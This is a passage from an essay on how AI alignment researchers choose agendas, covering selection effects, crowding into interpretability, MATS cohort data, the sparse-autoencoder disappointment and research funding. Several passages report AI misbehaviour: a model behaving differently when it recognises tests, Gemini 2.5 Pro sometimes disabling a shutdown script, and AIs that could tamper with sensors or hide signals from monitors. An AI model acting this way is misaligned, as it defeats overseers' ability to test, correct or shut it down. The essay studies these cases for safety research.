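Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob, with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. After a few months, she understands why the problem is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep funding him. Wentworth believes that Bob has made no progress on anything that matters, but Bob's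 output is easier to measure than his effect on humanity's survival.

Suppose 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. After a few months, 10 of the first group and 60 of the second have results, and everyone else leaves. The next newcomer sees 60 people working on easy problems and 10 on hard ones. If they count each person as a vote for that kind of problem, they will conclude that informed researchers favour the easy problems six to one, although the original 200 were evenly divided. They could correct for this only if they knew how many people had tried each kind of problem and left.

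Researchers who are still free to choose turn away from hard problems too, which selection does not explain. Wentworth illustrates this with Carol, who is also working on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would make some failures impossible to detect. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors at all, but she sees nowhere to start, so she flinches and goes back to something easier. She may then justify this by assuming the difficulty away, saying that partial progress is still useful, or hoping that near-term AI will solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

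Wentworth bases this mainly on conversations with researchers. He also mentions a workshop where people tried to solve puzzle-game levels in one attempt, and apparently very often made a level easier by assuming something false. The theory is hard to test because Wentworth treats researchers' reasons for their work as probable rationalisations, and someone who had carefully concluded that partial progress was useful would say the same thing as Carol. One commenter doubted that people flinch in this way, since alignment researchers tend to get credit for pointing out an important new difficulty. Another replied that people definitely do flinch.

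Other replies dispute the assumption that the easier work is useless. One commenter thought Wentworth was far too confident that the theoretical objections to debate are fatal, and suggested that some people give up on experiments at the first difficulty. Another drew a comparison with language models, which many experts dismissed as shallow pattern matching while others steadily improved them by making them larger. A later review of *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that much of what the post criticises is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer also says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS participants.

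The dispute over tractability is about whether the higher chance of getting a result on an easy problem makes up for the result's lower value. In the example with 200 newcomers, people on easy problems were six times as likely to produce a result, so they chose well if a result on a hard problem is worth less than six times as much as one on an easy problem. Wentworth thinks most easy results are worth nothing, so no difference in tractability could justify working on easy problems. A researcher who thinks easy results gradually add up to a solution will find the same choices reasonable.

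Wentworth blames recruitment for much of the problem. He thinks effective altruist student groups bring in fairly typical science undergraduates, who don't know enough to see a way into the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist. One reply argues that willingness to stay confused for years matters more than mathematical background, but such people would be hard for funders to assess because they would have little to show. Wentworth also wants these recruits to form a mostly separate community. Zollman's simulations give that idea some support, but only while the evidence about each approach remains poor.

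### Pay and usefulness to companies

Companies may also draw people towards work that improves their products. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* compares interpretability to the space race, which took up 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The post suggests that understanding a model's internals may likewise help researchers make it safer, but may also help them find inefficiencies and build a more powerful one. Researchers can then believe they are saving the world while companies pay them to improve capabilities. Newcomers see that these researchers are well paid, confident and part of a growing group, and copy them.

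As an example of such a benefit, the post cites the designers of Hyena, an alternative to a computationally expensive part of language models, who wrote that tests from mechanistic interpretability had informed their design. The example shows that interpretability can help people build better models, but not that companies hire interpretability researchers for that reason or that newcomers would otherwise work on something else.

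Commenters on the post proposed other explanations, which its author noted in a later review. One is that interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs, so it is a safe choice for someone who may leave the field. Another is that companies find interpretability work easy to judge because it uses skills they already have. Both explanations would hold even if interpretability never improved a product.

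Wentworth tells a different story about companies, in which the head of an AI company meets two safety thinkers. One holds views that rule out a race to build advanced AI, and the other holds views that could be stretched to permit it. The company adopts the second view and hires people who already hold it, so no researcher has to change their mind for money.

Some testimony suggests that product teams don't direct safety research. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there was still room for research without a commercial application even as the business grew, though staying insulated from commercial pressure is probably harder now. Another former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, which affected the projects people were willing to start. Such review would discourage research that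 might produce embarrassing results, without particularly favoring research that improves products.

Pay probably influences where people work more than which agenda they choose. A typical doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. If company pay were the main reason researchers cluster on interpretability, those whom companies don't pay should cluster there much less. Yet Saphra and Wiegreffe describe academics moving into the field to attract students and grants. It would be useful to compare researchers with similar skills at companies, nonprofits and universities.

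Commercially useful work can also be useful for safety, since customers and safety researchers both want models that do what people ask. But if a company would pay for the work anyway, a person who joins to improve safety is easier to replace, so they add less than the full value of the work.

### What scientists choose in other fields

Alignment is too young for good long-run data on topic choice, but there are large studies of other sciences. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry. They treated two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same article, then classified each link published from 1983 to 2008 by whether it had appeared before:

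| Type of link | Share of links |
|---|---|
| Already known | 85.8% |
| New link between known chemicals | 12.4% |
| Link involving a new chemical | 1.8% |

These shares hardly changed over 25 years, even though the number of possible but unexplored links for each known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists increasingly favour what they already know over new opportunities. These ratios probably exaggerate the missed opportunities, since most pairs of chemicals have no interesting relationship. The data also leave out failed projects, and riskier projects probably fail more often.

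Citations partly explain the caution. Articles with only known links got 8.38 citations on average, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. For someone who wants citations, a project on a new link is therefore worth trying only if it is at least 76% as likely to succeed as a conventional one (8.38/11.00), and a project on a new chemical only if it is at least 65% as likely. Foster and colleagues doubt that many risky projects are that likely to succeed. Scientists still take more risks than citations alone would justify, perhaps because they hope for a major prize. Articles by winners of any of 137 prizes contained unusually many new chemicals and links.

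This is evidence that scientists strongly prefer established topics, but it does not show that they copy each other. Avoiding risk, having the right equipment and building carefully on earlier results would each produce the same pattern.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026) comes closer to identifying a cause. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers, published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025, relied on AI. They placed papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, took random samples and measured how far each sample extended from its centre. Samples of AI papers extended 4.63% less far than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other. However, scientists who used AI published about three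 times as many papers as those who didn't and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Hao and colleagues also say that they cannot fully establish causation, and most of their data come from before large language models. Their most useful result for alignment is that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost nothing to do with how much scientists used AI on it, while the amount of available data seemed to matter a lot. Scientists could therefore have gathered on the same topics because the tools worked there, without paying attention to each other, which is closer to Wentworth's streetlight than to a cascade.

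Other recent work on AI tools is more mixed. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) finds that research using AI is on average more novel and more cited, but that the effect depends on how scientists use it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) discusses models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to stay in familiar areas, while sufficiently capable AI encourages them to explore. If these models are right, a study of older tools may not reliably predict the effects of current ones.

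Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas using five AI agent frameworks and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area and stayed closer to the papers the agents had started from. Newcomers who ask an agent what to work on may therefore all get much the same answer, which would affect their choices in the same way as a shared ranking.

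### Telling herding from good reasons

Many researchers can choose the same agenda without herding. If 200 people read the same convincing experiment and each decides to follow it up, they are responding to common evidence and would have made the same choice without seeing anyone else's. An agenda can also become too large without anyone copying anyone, as in the examples with mentors and short grants.

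One way to tell the causes apart is to see what newcomers do when a credible result makes a popular agenda look somewhat worse.

| Why people had been joining | What newcomers should do after the bad result |
|---|---|
| Others had joined | Stop joining quickly, even if the result is minor |
| The evidence favoured the agenda | Join less often, depending on how much the result changes the evidence |
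| Most mentors work on it | Keep joining until mentors move |
| It reliably produces papers | Keep joining while it still does |
| Companies hire for it | Keep joining while the jobs last |

This test follows from a contrast that Bikhchandani and colleagues draw. A cascade stays easy to break however many people join it, but when people benefit from doing what others do, each additional person makes the behaviour harder to change. The test is imperfect because several causes usually operate at once, and a result that seems minor to outsiders may be major to specialists.

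Shared tools are the clearest good reason to join a large agenda. In the earlier example with 450 people on agenda A and 100 on agenda B, a newcomer would add three times as much on B. If A's software, datasets and experienced mentors made newcomers more than three times as productive there, they should join A despite the crowding. The graduate could estimate this by asking how long a first project usually takes on each team. If a few engineers could build equally good tools for B in a year, newcomers would still be right to join A until someone did, but the field would lose something each year that nobody built them.

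## Interpretability as a test of whether the field herds

Since at least 2023, critics have complained that too many newcomers choose interpretability. If the field is herding, interpretability should have a larger share of it than well-informed people think it deserves, and one more researcher should add less there than elsewhere. Researchers should also have been slow to react to disappointing results. However, cascades, in which people copy earlier choices, break easily when new evidence appears, so a slow reaction would suggest that mentors, jobs and publishable results kept people in interpretability more than copying did.

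### How big interpretability is

A 2026 project counted AI safety papers by having a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. It identified 2,328 and sorted them into 17 topics. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the people working at 70 technical safety organisations. It puts each organisation in a single category and estimates its full-time staff, for a total of 645.

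| | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Staff at organisations in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 122 (19%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | no such category |
| Evaluations (papers: dangerous capabilities only) | 55 (2%) | 100 (16%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 (2%) | 11 (2%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 18 (3%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 11 (2%) |

Both counts have large gaps. The conference figures leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Control, the study of how to get useful work from AI systems that may be trying to subvert their users, has organisations devoted to it but only nine conference papers. Interpretability has 12 times as many papers as dangerous-capability evaluations, but its organisations have only 1.2 times as many staff.

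Most of the papers also come from outside the field's own institutions. Only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder. An academic who moves from image recognition to interpretability takes nobody away from agent foundations, but does make interpretability more crowded for the next newcomer.

The staff figures depend a lot on how McAleese labelled three companies. He counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, where they make up a third of the total, although Arb Research lists separate Anthropic teams for oversight, evaluations and control. He puts Google DeepMind's 30 under "misc" and OpenAI's 15 under language model safety, although both have interpretability teams. If none of Anthropic's 40 worked on interpretability, interpretability's share of staff would be 13%. If all of them did, along with everyone counted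 at the other two companies, it would be 26%. McAleese based the estimates on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and calls the final numbers intuitive guesses.

Arb Research counts by agenda instead of by organisation. It estimates that, besides the 100 to 200 people who reverse-engineer models, 20 to 40 try to extract knowledge that a model contains but does not output, and another 30 to 60 apply simple interpretability tools to specific safety problems. But its estimate for "iterative alignment", which the companies' training teams mostly do, is more than 500 people "in some sense". Interpretability is therefore the largest agenda only if most of those people don't count as alignment researchers.

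A share of 13% to 28% does not look excessive for an agenda that six of FAR AI's 17 experts thought would do most to reduce existential risk. There is a clearer imbalance within interpretability. O'Brien's respondents ranked validating and applying interpretability methods far above analyzing features and circuits, yet by Arb Research's figures, about 3.3 times as many people work on reverse engineering as on applying simple tools to safety problems. By the w/n rule, a typical newcomer should join the smaller group unless reverse engineering deserves more than 3.3 times the weight of applying simple tools.

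### What fellows work on

Fellowship figures come closer to showing what newcomers choose. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 52% of fellows' final talks featured interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. By a separate count, 44% of the cohort worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations, 17% on oversight or control and 8% on agent foundations. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, supervised 10 of the 63 fellows, roughly a third of those working on interpretability.

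Rocket and colleagues considered mechanistic interpretability over-represented and planned to shift places to evaluations, oversight and control. For summer 2024, MATS aimed to cut interpretability from 44% to 35% of fellows' research. It also says it deliberately reduced the share in winter 2025.

Newcomers' interest seems to have fallen less than the number of places. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* covers the summer 2026 cohort, who applied to streams, each run by one or more mentors. The figures leave out Nanda's stream, which chose its fellows separately. Many people applied to more than one kind of stream.

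| | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Share that at least one stream wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

Interpretability had the most applicants per stream, and its applicants had the lowest chance of being wanted. So a newcomer who would be equally good at interpretability and control had a better chance of getting a place in control. The crowding is evidence that interpretability was popular, but it could also reflect a shortage of interpretability mentors.

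The mentors also looked for different skills. With other scores equal, an applicant whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.2 times the odds of interesting mentors in an interpretability stream, but only 1.2 times the odds in control and oversight. MATS says in its commentary that control streams gave mathematics a strongly negative weight, which does not match its table. Mentors in interpretability streams were interested in only 41 applicants, so the estimate is rough. If it is right, interpretability competes with theory for the same mathematically strong newcomers, and theory loses more when one of them joins interpretability than when a typical applicant joins control.

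### From a handful of people to hundreds

Around 2020, only a handful of people worked on mechanistic interpretability. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda recalled hearing that neural networks were black boxes, then discovering Chris Olah's work on image models. Olah had found individual neurons that responded to curves, or to pictures connected with Donald Trump. Nanda later studied a small network trained to do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Understanding everything important inside a model seemed possible, and Nanda thought it was worth attempting even though researchers would quite likely fall short.

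Very few people worked on interpretability then, so those who chose it weren't following a crowd. Its potential payoff was also enormous, and someone looking for a neglected agenda could easily have chosen it. By 2025, the interviewer estimated that potentially hundreds of people were involved, and Nanda estimated a couple of hundred.

McAleese's list gives some idea of when the growth came. All ten of its interpretability organisations were founded in 2021 or later, six of them in 2024. Those six made up 40% of the technical safety organisations founded that year, and by 2025 they employed 69% of that group's staff. About half of the six organisations' staff worked at Goodfire. None of the five organisations on the list founded in 2025 is in the interpretability category, but five is too few to show a trend.

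In August 2023, before most of these organisations existed, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a widely read critique called "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". He reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce risk and found most of them weak. In particular, he thought using it to check models for deception was out of reach. He also argued that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work.

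Chris Potts of Stanford answers this kind of scepticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Since biologists have not given up, he thinks AI researchers should be at least as ambitious. Nanda makes a more modest comparison with biology, noting that biologists have learned a great deal without fully understanding any organism. By 2025, he accepted that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, but he thought no other method would either, and that one that finds it some of the time would still be useful alongside others.

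Segerie's objection about junior researchers needs a different answer, because interpretability could be well worth doing and still have too many newcomers. The best evidence on whether it does comes from the technique that many of them went on to study.

### The disappointment with sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The model represents far more concepts than a list has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hoped that each nonzero entry would stand for one concept that a person could recognise. Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" made the technique popular in late 2023, and Nanda's team spent much of 2024 working on it.

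The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations using only a few entries. It found designs that scored better but could not say what a better score meant. A perfect score would have been very useful, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls learning little in the first half of 2024.

The team learned more once it applied the technique. It had predicted that detectors built on autoencoders would handle unfamiliar cases better than simpler detectors, but this was mostly false. Probes, which look for a concept in the activations using something like linear regression, needed less computation and usually worked better. In one experiment on prompts that trick models into giving harmful help, simple probes detected harmful requests 99.9% of the time. Nanda warned 80,000 Hours' listeners not to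 be too impressed, because few people had yet had a chance to try to fool the probes.

Autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, then had several teams compete to find it. The winning team had an autoencoder, and its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. However, the teams could search some of the training data, which included a few obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions were little more than a clever text search.

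Nanda's team decided to give autoencoders lower priority. It still thought they worked for some purposes, but not well enough "to justify the field's levels of investment". This is the most direct evidence of overcrowding in this history, because it comes from people who had worked on the technique and had reason to defend it. But it concerns only one technique, and the team blames its slow progress on using the wrong measure. One or two groups could have tested the technique on real tasks before many others tried to improve their scores on that measure.

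Interpretability researchers had misread attractive results before. In one well-known experiment, David Bau's group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. The edit seemed to have replaced a fact, but later work suggested that it had added a much stronger one. When a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". Nanda still considers the original work valuable, but uses it to show how easily several explanations can fit the same result.

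Newcomers in 2025 got conflicting advice from prominent people. While Nanda's team was moving away from autoencoders, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

### Google DeepMind changes course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Nanda's team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Both the team's progress and other people's had been disappointing. Existing techniques worked poorly on large models, long chains of reasoning and models acting as agents. Newer models had also begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted, so there was more to study directly.

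The team's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took one prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested real use, and calculated the difference between the activations they produced. When they subtracted this difference while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction itself may have caused some of the bad behaviour, though DeepMind's team doubts it. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite the effort that had gone into them.

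The team drew on cases like this to develop a way of choosing projects. Researchers start with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. They then find a task on today's models that measures progress towards that goal, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers who prefer to follow their curiosity can do so for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, but should then look for a task that confirms they have found something.

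Comparative advantage comes in when they choose the goal. In the talk, Nanda describes a series of filters. The team keeps the problems that matter most for making advanced AI go well, then those that suit interpretability researchers, then those it can study on current models. It lists five strengths that it expects many interpretability researchers to share:

- They can work with a model's internals, whether or not the aim is to understand it.
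- They are used to investigating one puzzling behaviour in depth.
- They have experience of testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer.
- They can find the main factors behind a particular response.
- They have tools that suggest explanations nobody had thought of.

This is a looser idea of comparative advantage than the one in the assignment problem. The list compares interpretability researchers with other machine learning researchers, which is closer to personal fit. It leaves out what they would give up by leaving their old work and who else might take the new problem. The team partly accounts for who else might take it by favouring areas it considers neglected. For example, it says a researcher can have a much larger impact on understanding reasoning models than on autoencoders, because fewer people have explored reasoning models. It also warns that when a discovery goes viral,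 many others will have the same idea for a follow-up.

One of the team's projects raises doubts about how special these skills are. In a test where it solved maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This investigation took care and a good hypothesis, but no knowledge of the model's internals. DeepMind's team accepts that its scientific approach is "hardly unique to interpretability", although it thinks the approach is more common there than among people who build the most advanced models.

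Other projects relied more on interpretability training. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, two MATS fellows the team supervised, trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue. They kept the model from learning the cue by removing the corresponding directions from its activations, without changing the data. Two other fellows, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, compared a reasoning model with its base model. The models differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When the fellows generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, they recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

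The team also says in the post that it is "pretty hard to tell" whether reverse engineering is overcrowded. It believes that most people in interpretability prefer curiosity-driven science and that the next researcher would usually do more good with a practical task. But it wants reverse engineering to continue as one bet among several, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Nanda warned against massively scaling down the field. Nanda's view had shifted from a low chance that the field would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be a medium one.

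### Replies to the change of course

A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can show straight away that several of a programmer's assumptions were wrong, while print statements give only a little information at a time. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and argues that a safety method people understand is more likely to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

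Gao disputes the claim that reverse engineering has made little measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the improvement, because Gao's team trains models that are easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. Gao also says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

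The two sides would therefore judge the same year of work differently. A circuit that is 100 times simpler is a success for Gao, but DeepMind's team would ask what anyone can do with it. This makes it hard to say whether reverse engineers have been slow to respond to bad results, since by their own measures many of the results have been good. Not all of them have moved, and in 2026 some held a workshop on what statistical physics could contribute to ambitious interpretability.

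Part of the disagreement is about time. DeepMind's team wants research to pay off within about ten years and especially values work that would help if advanced AI arrives in two to five. One commenter on Gao's post thinks a "promising" agenda should mean one that could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That commenter also argues that practical methods have a limited future because using a signal to correct a model creates an incentive for the model to hide that signal. A second commenter doubts that a human could ever fully understand a large model, but still wants the field to include reverse engineering because it may produce new tools. A third is glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying different approaches.

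*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that both camps are right about something important and both miss something. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* is less even-handed. Its author can imagine ambitious interpretability providing guarantees, such as proof that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, but cannot see how pragmatic interpretability would change the field's overall prospects.

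Others worry about what the new standard will reward. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers must do the extra work of studying internals and then compete on results with simpler methods that skip it. Work that beats those methods will survive whether or not anyone understands the model better. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman objects that calls for practical work will remain ambiguous until researchers formalise what a "concrete task" is. Without a formal definition, a team can choose a task that happens to suit its favourite technique, which would bring back the problem DeepMind's team had with autoencoders.

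In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo objected that the team's way of choosing work, by comparative advantage and expected impact within ten years, steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work and that such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

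Ngo harshly criticises the field's habits but thinks mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations are almost the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good. These are the two areas in which the graduate has job offers. Some people who accept the complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* that researchers favour easy problems also make an exception for interpretability, because parts of it, such as trying to identify the concepts a model uses, come close to the hard problems. But well-informed people who value interpretability can still disagree about which kind a newcomer should do. Ngo's exception is mainly for ambitious work, while Nanda's team thinks the next researcher should probably choose practical work.

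### A fashion, or a field that learned

The evidence that interpretability became a fashion is strongest for late 2023 and 2024. A published critique had already warned about the number of junior researchers, nearly half of a leading fellowship cohort was working on the agenda, and a single mentor supervised a sixth of that cohort. A popular technique then took up much of the field's effort for over a year before one of its main users concluded that it deserved less. About three MATS cohorts ran in that time, so some newcomers probably specialised in the technique shortly before its leading users moved on.

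However, the people with the most influence over newcomers did respond. MATS began shifting places away from interpretability within months of the winter cohort. Nanda's team tested its own technique, published the disappointing results and changed its goals within about two years of the first excitement, which is quick for a research field. There was also a reasonable case for trying autoencoders at the start, when nobody knew whether they would give a readable list of a model's concepts.

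Whether the early crowding into interpretability was wasteful depends largely on how well people's skills transferred. The projects on test awareness and misleading cues suggest that skills can transfer well, but the team picked these examples because they had worked. Nobody has tracked how many of the hundreds of people who entered interpretability in those years now do useful work, or compared them with similar newcomers to other agendas.

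The evidence fits overcrowding around one technique better than herding into the whole agenda. Experts never agreed that interpretability deserved much less than its share, and one more researcher on a well-chosen safety task may still add a lot. The case is much weaker for one more person improving autoencoder scores in 2024. Researchers could have ended up on the same technique because they share a taste, without copying each other. DeepMind's team admits that interpretability researchers, including its own members, have a strong bias towards elegant and complicated methods.

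Future counts by agenda may not show this kind of change. A researcher who leaves reverse engineering to build monitors for deception may keep the same job title and still count as working on interpretability. DeepMind's team says it does not much care whether people still call it a mechanistic interpretability team. The field's work could become more varied while the share counted as interpretability stays the same.

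The new approach could also become crowded, since a well-known team has publicly asked others to join it. The midpoints of Arb Research's estimates are 150 people on reverse engineering and 45 on practical work. If the two deserve equal numbers of people, about 50 should switch. If 100 did, practical work would have 145 people and reverse engineering 50, an imbalance about as large as the original but in the other direction.

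## Ways of coordinating researchers' choices

To avoid overshooting, researchers need to know what others are about to do, or someone has to control how many can move. Alignment organisations already attempt both by publishing maps and surveys, offering grants for particular areas and deciding how many newcomers to train on each agenda.

### Maps of the field

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) opened by arguing that nobody can improve how a field divides its effort without knowing how it divides it now. At the time, alignment had almost no shared record of who was working on what, which ideas people had given up and which they had only renamed. In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations, researchers who could see what only a few colleagues were working on crowded onto the easier project. A survey of the field is the obvious remedy.

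Later editions took more work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) took about an hour per entry, and Arb Research's 2025 edition took about two. According to *Methodology*, the number of links grew from about 200 in 2023 to 800 in 2025, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew about. The review also lists inactive agendas in a "graveyard", which helps newcomers find out whether anyone has already tried an agenda that nobody is working on now.

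The maps are much less useful for following changes over time. The 2023 edition gives a guess of about 1,000 people working on nudging models towards better outputs, and the 2025 edition gives a guess of more than 500. The number almost certainly didn't halve, so most of the difference must come from how the reviewers guessed. For ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the 2023 guess was 80, with a question mark, compared with 100 to 200 for reverse engineering in 2025. Some of that increase is probably real, since several interpretability organisations started in 2024, but the reviewers also redrew the categories each year. So the maps can't reliably show which agendas are growing, which would be useful to know for someone who needs two years of training.

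They also favour agendas that are already established. Arb Research tried to include early ideas but admits that it mostly captured work that people can already write papers about. Mistakes also do more damage to small agendas. In the comments on the Arb Research review, someone from AE Studio reported that the entry on their work linked to the right outputs but gave them invented titles and listed a critique that did not exist. Readers interested in interpretability would find dozens of other papers to correct such an error, but those interested in a tiny agenda might read only that entry.

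A review of the field shows what people work on now, but newcomers also need to know what others plan to work on. The 2023 review's lead author suggested, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now". If every reader had acted on that remark, the next review would have shown the result a year too late. Arb Research has considered updating the review continuously, which would shorten the delay. Listing how many people each agenda's research groups expect to hire or train in the coming year would help even more.

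### Surveys of skills in demand

Surveys of employers address a different failure, in which people train for work that has enough applicants and leave other jobs empty. As of 2018, 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations in the effective altruism community every year about which skills they most needed. *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?* (Todd, 2017) describes a related exercise in which 12 organisations estimated how large an annual donation from someone would have to be to be as good as having that person as an employee. The amounts were much more than most people could afford to give.

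Todd warned that the organisations might be biased upwards. An employer who exaggerates a shortage gets more applicants, and most of the harm from an unsuccessful search falls on the applicants. The surveys also covered only demand. By 2018, 80,000 Hours had not surveyed the skills that people in the community already had and was relying on impressions, for example that mathematics and software engineering were common and operations skills scarce.

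Shortages can also end before people finish training to fill them. In the discussion of *comparative advantage in the talent market*, one reader concluded that a job 80,000 Hours recommended now would almost certainly not be the best choice by the time the reader was ready for it. 80,000 Hours replied that this was too strong, but admitted that nobody can predict shortages precisely. The most needed people had been web developers, then AI strategy researchers, then operations staff. 80,000 Hours suggested that people with broad skills should do whatever was most needed at the time, and planned to start asking employers which shortages they expected in five years.

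Newcomers to alignment are safer responding to a shortage of a general skill than to a shortage of researchers on one agenda. Someone who learns to design careful experiments because evaluations teams need that skill can use it in interpretability if evaluations teams fill up. Someone who spends two years on the mathematics of the learning-theoretic agenda has fewer other places to use it.

### What it costs to redirect a scientist

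Funders can pay people to work on a neglected agenda, but this may take a lot of money. The best evidence comes from US medical research. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how scientists responded to targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH also runs open competitions, where scientists propose their own topics. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants.

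Myers used text-comparison software to measure how far scientists' new proposals were from their earlier publications. The software scores two documents as more similar if they often mention the same rare topics. Scientists needed about a fourfold increase in expected funding to move one standard deviation further from their past work.

One standard deviation is a surprisingly small move. Myers gives the example of virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. They might next test a dengue vaccine in the same species, or a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Myers estimates that they would prefer the DNA vaccine project only if they expected it to bring four times as much money. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

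The size of the grant mattered much less than the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists whose past work was in the top percentile of similarity to a call were far more likely to apply, an effect about 100 times as large as for scientists at the 80th percentile. A targeted call therefore mostly attracts scientists already closest to the topic.

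Targeted calls may still be worth the money. In the 2018 draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research looked about equal. In the published version, Myers thought the extra cost might be more than offset by the higher productivity of the scientists who pursued targeted grants.

Alignment researchers are probably cheaper to redirect than virologists. A single piece of biomedical equipment can cost over $100,000 and be useless for another topic, whereas alignment researchers can use the same computing power on most empirical agendas. They still lose some of the value of what they know when they switch. If the fourfold figure applied, a funder would have to offer $600,000 to draw someone away from a $150,000 project, and could fund four newcomers for the same money. The estimate is for expected funding, so raising the chance of winning the same grant from 10% to 40% might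 also work. Newcomers such as the graduate have less past work to leave behind, so a funder who wants to change the portfolio should concentrate on people who have not yet specialised.

### Calls for research on named topics

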